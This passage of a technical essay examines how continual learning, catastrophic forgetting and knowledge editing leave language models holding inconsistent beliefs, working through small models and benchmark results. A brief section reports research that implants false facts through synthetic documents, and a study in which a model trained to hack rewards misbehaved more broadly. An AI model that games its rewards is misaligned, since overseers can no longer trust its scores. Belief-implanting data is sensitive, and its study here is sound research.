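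Sorting claims by topic reduces the work further. If the learner divides 10,000 claims into 100 topics of 100, it can check every pair within a topic with 4,950 comparisons. Together, the topics contain about 1% of all the pairs in memory, so the method works if most conflicts fall within that 1%. Johnson-Laird and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, since beliefs about Walt Whitman have nothing to do with beliefs about golf. They acknowledge that conflicts between the separate sets can remain.

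According to Cherniak, large sets of beliefs take too long to search, but small ones make it too likely that the search will miss the relevant belief. He imagines Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame. Smith holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Because he is looking for a source of light, he doesn't consult what he knows about ignition.

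Sorting claims by topic works badly for conflicts between levels of abstraction, because a general rule belongs to every topic it covers. The shop agent might well file its rule about cents under electronics, where it learned the rule, and then overlook it when reading about books. It could instead include its most general rules in every check. With 100 such rules and 100 claims per topic, each new claim would need only about 200 comparisons.

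This is a good answer to the third premise as it stands, but the learner still has to find the claims that an update affects. Cherniak asks how anyone can decide to recall a particular item without already having it in mind. A record of which conclusions depend on which claims would help. Truth maintenance systems keep such a record, but the learner has to write down each dependence when it draws the conclusion.

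### Errors that show up in use

Perhaps the learner doesn't need to search for conflicts, because the conflicts that matter will cause visible trouble. Cherniak discusses experiments by the psychologist W. J. McGuire on what he called the Socratic effect: merely asking people to state logically related beliefs tends to make those beliefs more consistent. Stating the beliefs brings them into working memory together, where people can compare them. A learner that often uses its knowledge would bring conflicting notes together in the same way, and notes that are never used together might never do any harm. Use would then be the "something else" in the argument's conclusion.

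For this to work, someone has to notice that a result is wrong. The shop agent's total was less than half the correct one, but a user who doesn't know the prices could easily accept it. The agent might then save the wrong total as a fact, so the conflict would have produced another false claim.

People can also miss a conflict when the conflicting claims are brought together. Johnson-Laird and colleagues report an experiment in which people judged whether several statements about a chair could all be true. When the first possibility that came to mind fitted every statement, 97% of the judgements were correct, compared with only 39% when people had to reject it and look for another. Another experiment used problems chosen because people tend to overlook what is false. People judged 27% of these correctly, compared with 86% of similar control problems. These results count against the model's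 assumption that a check never misses a conflict, although they come from people, and language models may fail in different places.

Use can also expose an error too late, as it probably would for Smith. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployed software to correct developers' assumptions, but they combine this with measures that limit the damage while the evidence comes in. Use is a good way to find errors that are frequent, visible and do little harm, but it is much less reliable for finding errors in a rule that the learner seldom applies and that does serious harm when applied.

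### Models trained only once

Models that don't learn during use are also inconsistent, so continual learning may not be the cause. Li and colleagues tested a BERT-based model that wasn't being updated, and it often broke a simple logical constraint.

A large set of beliefs may be inconsistent simply because of its size. Cherniak considers a person who says "at least some of my beliefs are false". The person is very probably right, yet adding this belief to the others guarantees that they cannot all be true. The statement would be absurd from someone with only two beliefs, but it is reasonable from someone with a lifetime's worth, because so large a set is very likely inconsistent already. This reasoning doesn't depend on when the person acquired the beliefs, so it should also apply to a large frozen model.

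The objection is right that inconsistency alone is no evidence of harm from continual learning. Training is itself a long series of small updates, made from text that contradicts itself, so some of the same causes may be at work before deployment. What changes at deployment is that a frozen model keeps the conflicts it has, while a continual learner can gain or lose them. If the learner starts with N(0) conflicts, the model gives

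N(t) = v/d + (N(0) − v/d)(1 − d)ᵗ.

Suppose a system has 500 conflicts when it enters service and each update then adds one. If d is 0.01, the number of conflicts falls towards 100, and continual learning makes the system more consistent than it would have been if frozen. If d is 0.0001, the number rises towards 10,000.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could freeze one copy of a system, let another copy learn from use, and ask both the same set of linked questions at regular intervals. They would have to score consistency separately from accuracy, because the frozen copy's answers will go out of date even if they never start to contradict one another. If the argument is right, the rate of broken constraints will rise in the copy that keeps learning, and will rise further as its memory grows.

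## Forgetting in networks whose weights keep changing

A neural network uses largely the same weights for every question, so changing them to alter one answer can also alter others that should have stayed the same. The severe form of this is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model small enough to work through by hand shows how it happens.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a network predicts what a customer owes for two items. Its input (x₁, x₂) is how many of each item the customer takes, its weights (w₁, w₂) are its estimates of the two prices in dollars, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A it learns that the two items together cost $2, so the input is (1,1) and the target is 2. In task B it learns that the first item is free, so the input is (1,0) and the target is 0.

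Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Starting from (0,0), training on A raises both weights equally until they reach (1,1). Training on B then lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂'s input is zero. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of (0,2) would have satisfied both tasks, but nothing in B's data indicates that w₂ should rise.

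A single training step on B changes the answer to A by

−η · e · (x_A · x_B)

where η is the step size, e is B's output minus its target, and x_A · x_B is the dot product of the two inputs. To get the dot product, one multiplies the inputs position by position and adds the results, which here gives 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. The damage is proportional to this overlap. If B had instead taught the network how much more the first item costs than the second, its input would have been (1,−1), the dot product would have been zero, and A's answer would not have moved. In a deep network the formula holds approximately for a small step if one replaces the inputs with gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to each weight.

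The same overlap lets a network generalise. If the first item used to cost $1 and has just become free, the pair now costs $1, and the drop in A's answer is correct. B's data does not show whether the price has changed.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, it no longer answered the old ones properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a second experiment, on lists of paired items, a network that trained on both lists at once learned both, so a lack of capacity did not explain the forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*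 (2026) cites a later proof that classifiers trained on one task after another can forget even when a single solution would fit every task.

### Replay, penalties and separate weights

Researchers have three main kinds of remedy: they replay old data, penalise changes to important weights, or give new tasks weights of their own.

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together leads to (0,2), the only weights that fit both. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a toy model that can mix an old behaviour with a new one. If supervised training uses only new data, the best fit gives the old behaviour a weight of zero. Adding old examples prevents this. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay in a current language model built on Nemotron 3 Super. Some of the replayed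 examples come from Nemotron's published training data, and the unmodified Nemotron 3 Super generated others.

Adding general-purpose data is less reliable than replaying the data the model learned from. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on a broad set of instructions and found no consistent advantage for the broad set, which slightly increased forgetting in mathematics and reasoning. But replay takes more space and time as experience grows, and it brings back whatever the old data contained, including facts that have since become outdated.

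Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old data while it trains on B. It minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the error on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much a small change in weight i would alter the network's answers on A. The network can change unimportant weights freely but pays heavily for changing important ones.

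In the two-weight model both weights matter equally to A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as L_B, training ends at (0.5, 1), which gives wrong answers for both tasks: 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A stronger penalty would reduce A's error and increase B's by the same amount. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it cannot capture that lowering w₁ is harmless to A if w₂ rises to match. A full Fisher information matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights, would capture this and lead to (0, 2). But a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 billion billion entries, so in practice researchers keep only the diagonal.

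The remaining approach freezes the old weights and adds new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular version, trains a small set of extra weights alongside a frozen language model. In the example, the network could keep the weights (1,1) and learn a third weight of −1 that is active only when the question is about the first item alone. The network then answers both tasks correctly. But the old weight for the second item is still 1, so the network outputs prices of $0 for the first item, $1 for the second and $2 for the two together.

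| How the network learns B | Pair (should be 2) | First item (should be 0) | Second item (should be 2) | Do the prices add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Replay of A | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Separate weight for B | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

So a network can forget and still be consistent, as in the first row, or remember everything and become inconsistent, as in the last. The separate weight would get a perfect score if tested only on A and B. Large networks are not linear, and their answers need not add up even after plain training, but the example is still a reason to be careful with methods that prevent forgetting by keeping new knowledge apart from old.

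### Temporary drops and loss of plasticity

Replay does not fully protect old abilities during training. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (1,1) and trains on A and B together with a step size of one half. A has no error at first, so the first step follows B alone and moves the weights to (0.5, 1). A's answer drops from 2 to 1.5, rises to 1.75 after the second step, and then approaches 2. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (Matthias De Lange and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in deep networks by testing them throughout training instead of only at the end of each task, and called the temporary drop the stability gap. *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting spiked whenever the training data moved to a new subject, and then settled.

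A company that tests each version before release, as Cursor does, can keep users from encountering such a drop. A model that updated itself after every conversation would be answering questions during the drop. If it also kept written notes, it could save a wrong answer that stayed in them after the drop ended.

A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training networks on long sequences of tasks, until standard methods learned no better than a shallow network. They restored the ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units. The two-weight model can't lose plasticity, because it responds to an error the same way whatever its weights are. In a deep network, a unit can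 come to output zero for every input, and gradient descent then no longer changes it. Unlike forgetting, a loss of plasticity leaves old knowledge in place after it has become stale.

### Language models and on-policy training

Developers usually update a language model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that successive rounds of fine-tuning can erode general ability, instruction following and safety training.

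In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. As the model improved at the new task, its benchmark scores stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics.

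Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does (58% in the small network). They then calculated which correct labels would change the small network's answer probabilities least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

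In this account, reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it trains on answers the model already tends to give, which is called on-policy training. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed the penalties for wrong answers but kept training the model on its own answers, it still forgot little. Reinforcement learning on other data may lack this protection. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy method, which also learns from data the current model did not produce. The paper reports catastrophic forgetting in all its training runs until an added penalty kept the model close to its original answers.

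More recent work has weakened the claim in two ways. First, models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning do sometimes forget badly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because some used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which might already have been trained on similar material. They took models that process both images and text and trained them in sequence on five datasets from 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting.

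Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be small on the old tasks, and that its value on the new task is a good guide only when the tasks are similar. The two-weight model supports them. Weights of (0,1) and (0,2) give exactly the same answer to B, so no measurement on B can distinguish the network that forgot A from the one that didn't. They also prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

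B √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. This is only an upper limit, so a model can move a long way without forgetting much. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case of this. Their model moved further from the original after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, yet it kept 72.5% of the internal components that the original used for the task, compared with 59.0%. They studied only one small model, however, and began the reinforcement learning from the supervised version.

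In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models learned a sequence of tasks with little forgetting, but only when reinforcement learning was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three led to catastrophic forgetting.

The other challenge is that supervised fine-tuning may cause less forgetting than people thought. At first, on-policy training looked like a possible fix for forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Both get the same question, but only the teacher gets an expert's answer. The student writes its own answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A model with 7 billion weights learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn this way and kept each skill, whereas with ordinary supervised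 fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and did worse on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak a teacher.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, then repeated parts of that study with other training settings. With the settings that scored best on tool use, supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on its earlier abilities. When the model was trained on chemistry and then on tool use, these settings preserved chemistry about as well as self-distillation did. They found a similar result in a setting from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which had also attributed reduced forgetting to on-policy data. There, supervised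 fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss on other tasks.

Joshi and colleagues still found self-distillation less sensitive to its settings, which matters for a system that updates itself without an engineer to choose them. The large gap between supervised and on-policy training in earlier papers now seems to be at least partly a result of how researchers chose settings. Both methods could forget badly when settings were chosen only by the score on the new task, so a continual learner would need to test old abilities after each update, whichever method it used.

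### Updating fewer weights

Another way to limit the damage is to reduce the overlap. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token. During an update, they counted how often the new text used each slot and compared this with how often ordinary text used it. They then trained only the slots that the new text used unusually often, about 500 at a time for single facts, and froze the rest of the model.

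In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another and was tested on a separate set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates, which change only selected memory slots. Sparse updates taught the model the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The slots had to be chosen carefully, because training every slot that the new text used still caused catastrophic forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots to already trained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

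This is strong evidence that shared weights cause much of the loss. However, the method may harm consistency between levels. It protects the slots that many different texts use, and general knowledge may well be stored there. If so, a new fact that ought to change a general rule would leave the rule untouched. Lin and colleagues tested whether unrelated knowledge survived, which does not show whether related knowledge changed when it should have.

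### When forgetting causes a conflict

Suppose a network has learned that birds normally fly and that penguins do not. If later training erases the exception, the network will probably apply the rule and answer that penguins fly, which is wrong but not inconsistent. If training erases the rule instead, the network may still answer that robins, gulls and sparrows fly while denying that birds normally do, and those answers conflict. If it only became unsure whether birds normally fly, it would have forgotten the rule without contradicting it.

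Forgetting creates an inconsistency when a network keeps one of two linked answers and replaces the other with a false one. This can happen when the two answers depend on partly different weights and later training damages one answer more than the other. Most studies of forgetting report an average score over unrelated benchmarks. That average could fall because the network no longer has an answer, because its answers are wrong but consistent with each other, or because they contradict each other.

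Rahmati and colleagues come closer to separating the levels of abstraction. They trained small language models on paragraphs about linked relations and withheld one relation from each group. For example, a model might be told that Sarah is the mother of both John and Jane, but not that John and Jane are siblings. The withheld relation follows logically from the stated ones in 60% of their patterns. They then measured how often a model wrongly answered a question it had once got right.

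They also tested whether training on an abstract version of each example reduces interference. On first meeting a paragraph, the model trains on the original and on a copy with the names masked, using the combined loss

L = α · L_abstract + (1 − α) · L_original

with α = 0.5. It then takes four more training steps on the original alone. The reasoning is that names differ from one paragraph to the next and pull the weights in different directions, while relations such as "mother of" recur. The table compares this with plain fine-tuning and with replay from a store of 100 earlier examples.

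| Model | Answers lost | Plain | Replay | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Stated relations | 7.67% | 6.35% | 6.79% |
| | Withheld relations | 7.07% | 6.26% | 6.43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Stated relations | 4.96% | 4.83% | 5.07% |
| | Withheld relations | 11.66% | 11.61% | 10.35% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | Stated relations | 1.58% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| | Withheld relations | 3.00% | 1.46% | 0.60% |

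With plain training, the larger Qwen model lost withheld relations more than twice as often as stated ones. In some groups it could presumably still name both of Sarah's children but no longer identify them as siblings, which would count as a broken constraint. The published rates don't show whether this happened, because they don't match each lost answer with the stated relations it follows from.

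Abstraction reduced the loss of withheld relations in all three models, but usually by about a percentage point or less in the Qwen models. It also slightly increased the loss of stated relations in the larger Qwen model. In the smallest model, replay did better than abstraction on both measures. The benefit of abstraction seems to come from the structure of the abstract examples. When Rahmati and colleagues recombined masked sentences at random, the smallest model lost 11.63% of its stated relations, more than with plain training.

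The second benchmark uses stories that illustrate proverbs. Replay raised accuracy on the training stories from 86.7% to 89.4%, but lowered it on new stories about the same proverbs from 60.9% to 59.7%. With abstraction, accuracy was 86.8% on the training stories and 61.4% on the new ones. The differences on new stories are small, but they suggest that rehearsing particular examples does not necessarily preserve the general lesson the model drew from them.

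## New facts that do not reach their consequences

Forgetting changes answers that should have stayed the same, but an update can also fail to change answers that it should. The network then gives the new fact when asked for it directly and contradicts it when asked about it indirectly.

### One move to Rome

Suppose a language model has learned that Elena Marsh, the cellist in a string quartet, lives in London. She moves to Rome, and an update teaches the model the sentence "Elena Marsh lives in Rome".

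| Question | Answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: in which city does Elena Marsh have her home? | London | Rome |
| Country: in which country does she live? | United Kingdom | Italy |
| Reverse: which member of the quartet lives in Rome? | None | Elena Marsh |
| Two-step: which river runs through the city where she lives? | Thames | Tiber |
| Unrelated: where was she born? | Leeds | Leeds |

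A model that has only learned to complete the new sentence may get the paraphrase right and still answer the next three questions as before. Its answers that she lives in Rome and that she lives in the United Kingdom cannot both be true, because Rome is in Italy and she has one home. If it instead answered that it didn't know the country, it would not contradict itself, but either answer would count as a broken constraint under τ.

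The reverse question mentions the quartet because "Who lives in Rome?" has millions of correct answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question, and that a carelessly designed test may reward a model for reversing facts it should not reverse.

Knowledge editing is the insertion of particular facts into a trained model. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Elena Marsh, home city, Rome). An edit δ replaces o with o*. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the edit's ripple effect R(δ) as the set of triples that the model would also have to add, change or delete. Changing Elena's home city has a small ripple effect. If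 Rome passed from Italy to France, the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in the city and the country of everyone who lives there would also change.

### Two ways to insert a fact

Local editing changes a small part of the network. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a layer as a lookup memory. When the model reads "Elena Marsh", the layer receives a vector k, the key, and returns a vector Wk, the value, from which later layers produce facts about her. ROME finds a new value v* that makes the model say "Rome", then changes the layer's weights W so that k leads to v*. In simplified form (ROME also adjusts for the inputs the layer usually receives), the new weights are

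W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying by k gives W′k = v*, as intended. For any other input x, the layer's output shifts by (v* − Wk)(kᵀx)/(kᵀk), so the effect depends on how much x overlaps with k, much as in the two-weight model. A paraphrase contains Elena's name and produces nearly the same key. The reverse question doesn't contain her name, so the edit may hardly affect it. The river question contains her name, but ROME computes v* only to produce the word "Rome", and later layers may need other information to get from the city to its river.

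MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. A related method, MEND, trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into local edits.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on documents that contain the fact. This can change far more weights, but it only trains the model to predict each next word in the order the documents use. Training on "Elena Marsh lives in Rome" teaches the model to predict "Rome" after her name, but not her name after "Rome". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the weights that would store the reverse stay at zero when training uses only forward statements.

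Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model that was then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that it persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, worked better. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a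 reversal task on which Llama scored zero. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds signs that models which answer in both directions store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a later update could change one and leave the other unchanged.

### Tests of ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from 2,000 recent additions to the database Wikidata and 2,000 invented changes, half of them to facts about popular subjects. The benchmark's questions cover logical consequences, two-step combinations and other names for the same subject, as well as facts that should stay the same. They tested a model only on edits it could repeat and questions whose supporting facts it already knew.

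Average accuracy after weight editing was between 38% and 66%. After ROME edits, the model GPT-J got logical consequences right in 53.8% of tests on randomly chosen subjects but in only 5.5% on popular ones, which have more facts attached to them. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model still gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them, declined to answer in 31% to 45%, and produced a wrong object or irrelevant text in the rest. Keeping the old answer, as in the Rome example, was therefore the least common kind of failure.

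*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of up to four facts. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and place the headquarters of the University of Glasgow in Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator is based. The paper used only chains in which GPT-J could already state every original fact, and counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered any one of three phrasings of the question.

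| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before invented edits | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Before real changes | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| After MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| After MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |

Near-perfect recall of an edit therefore did not show that the model could use it. Writing out the steps helps because the model can state the edited fact and then reason from that text. With MEND on real changes, this recovered most of the loss. Performance also fell as the number of edits grew. With the steps written out, MEMIT scored 11.8% when Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for one question at a time, but 5.4% when they inserted the edits for 3,000 questions together.

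The gap also appears in newer models than GPT-J, a small model from 2021, and with fine-tuning as well as local edits. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) follows models during fine-tuning and calls the difference the "Knowing–Using Gap". Recall nears its maximum within a few passes through the data, while accuracy on questions that chain facts together stays at or below 61%. Larger models still show the gap, and inserting more facts tends to widen it, as one would expect from the argument for accumulation.

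### How deeply a model holds a new fact

Fine-tuning does better when the documents spell out a fact's consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and described in detail a world in which each was true. They used a language model to turn each description into about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, then fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model on these mixed with ordinary web pages.

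They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned model usually acted as if the false fact were true. AlphaEdit, a recent local editing method, often implanted one aspect of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it. Variety among the documents was a main reason fine-tuning worked, which fits the simple explanation that the document writer had already worked out many of the fact's consequences.

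The result was less coherent for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law held incompatible claims about gravity in its weights. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning did not resolve such conflicts. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions, but this had almost no effect on its implanted beliefs. In one transcript, the reasoning includes the common advice of 350°F but still ends at 450°F. This is evidence against the idea that a learner will repair its conflicts as it uses its knowledge, at least where it learned the false claim from thousands of documents.

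Other work suggests limits to how far such training generalises. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely after it later learned to hack rewards, but they did not. The model had to apply a general claim to its own conduct, which is a larger step than applying baking temperatures to oven code.

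### Thousands of edits in a row

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called WikiBigEdit to test long sequences of updates. It contains 506,035 questions and answers in eight batches, based on changes between snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. They tested five models with about 7 billion weights each.

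In the results for Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. Within 10,000 updates, WISE, which keeps edited weights separate and was designed for long sequences, fell to roughly the accuracy the model had before any editing. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA worked fairly well for about 100,000 updates and then deteriorated. Merging each new set of LoRA weights with the earlier ones, instead of continuing to train the same weights, kept accuracy stable over the whole sequence.

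Newer methods withstand more edits, and researchers now partly understand why older ones failed. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), repeated edits distort the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effects, and the model's general abilities depend on these directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several successful methods share a normalisation step and collapse immediately without it. The step makes successive updates nearly orthogonal, so the overlap in the formula for W′ almost vanishes and each edit barely affects the others. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that leading methods still do much worse with 10,000 edits made in sequence than with the same edits made in one batch, and proposes a sequential method that yields exactly the same weights as the batch.

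How long edits appear to survive also depends on the test. In *HiEdit* (2026), a model still answered correctly about both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits, while the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), when tested on following instructions, had begun to decline on one Llama model after 40 edits. Keeping an edit is also easier than using it, and a method could retain all 20,000 facts without carrying any of them through to their consequences. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models to use new facts by embedding the facts in stories and having the models practise multi-step questions about them. Over five successive batches, its models lost only a little of what they had learned from earlier ones, but five batches is a short sequence.

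### Categories and their members

Elena's city and her country are both particular facts about her. Conflicts between levels of abstraction are more direct when an edit changes a subject's category. *TAXI* (2024) makes such edits and checks whether the subject's properties change to match. If an edit made the spaniel a kind of bird, for instance, the model should also predict that spaniels have feathers.

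An edit can also change what the category means. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after editing methods rewrote a concept's definition, models still classed the old instances under it. A model might accept a new definition of "bird" that excludes penguins and still call a penguin a bird, which is a cross-level inconsistency in the strict sense. Models also deteriorated faster under concept edits than under fact edits. With ROME, 100 concept edits brought performance very low.

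The evidence is mixed on whether more abstract knowledge is always harder to edit. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT edited abstract knowledge less effectively than specific knowledge in two GPT-2 models, but found no significant difference for fine-tuning. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) found only a minor difference between editing concepts at the bottom of a hierarchy and editing those in the middle. Edits were easier when the new definition came from the same broader class as the old one.

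Image classifiers can face this problem when they learn a general class and a more specific one at different times. *IIRC* (Abdelsalam et al., 2020), short for Incremental Implicitly-Refined Classification, is a benchmark for this case, in which a network learns "bear" in one task and "polar bear" in a later one. Each training image has only one label, even when two apply. After the second task, the network should label a polar bear as both a polar bear and a bear, without labelling every bear a polar bear. In a version of the benchmark listed in *HCV* (2021), the network learns "car" in the first task, "ambulance", "limousine" and "sports car" in the second, and "jeep" in the third.

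If Y is the set of correct labels for an image and Ŷ the set that the network gives, the score is

(|Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Y ∪ Ŷ|) × (|Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Ŷ|).

The first factor, the Jaccard similarity, penalises missing and surplus labels. The second, precision, penalises surplus labels again. For a polar bear, "bear" and "polar bear" together score 1, and "polar bear" alone scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Adding "grizzly" to the two correct labels gives 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, so a wrong extra label lowers the score slightly more than a missing parent does.

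| Method | After 1 task | After 2 | After 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LUCIR | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| iCaRL, normalised version | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

These are average scores on the largest version, which uses ImageNet photographs. Methods that train a network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, as iCaRL does, did relatively well, but they tended to give too many labels per image. A network that always recognised the polar bear and never added "bear" would still score 0.5 on those images, so most of the loss in the table must have a more basic cause than a failure to connect the levels, probably ordinary forgetting.

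### When the right answer is undefined

All of these tests rely on someone knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Suppose a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. An edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. If the edit is that the moon is made of cheese, the history of the solar system would also have to change, in ways nobody can list.

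What a model should conclude from a new claim also depends on its other beliefs and on the claim's source. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" includes neither. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit, since it may express the views of different people in different contexts.

The objection applies to some of the benchmarks. One edit in MQuAKE makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and the expected answer assumes that he still works at the University of Glasgow. But if Watt had created a Pixar character, he might well have worked for Pixar, and the old answer, Emeryville, where Pixar is based, would then be right. The 3,000-question subset also contained conflicting edits, which Zhong and colleagues corrected in 2024. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a footballer's change of team may change his country of residence, which is likely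 but doesn't necessarily follow.

In the Rome example, the country and the river follow from the new fact, but whether Elena has left the quartet or learned Italian does not, so a fair test would leave those two questions out. The objection therefore accounts for some of the measured inconsistency, but not for the failures on strict consequences or on real changes in the world, where MEMIT did worst.

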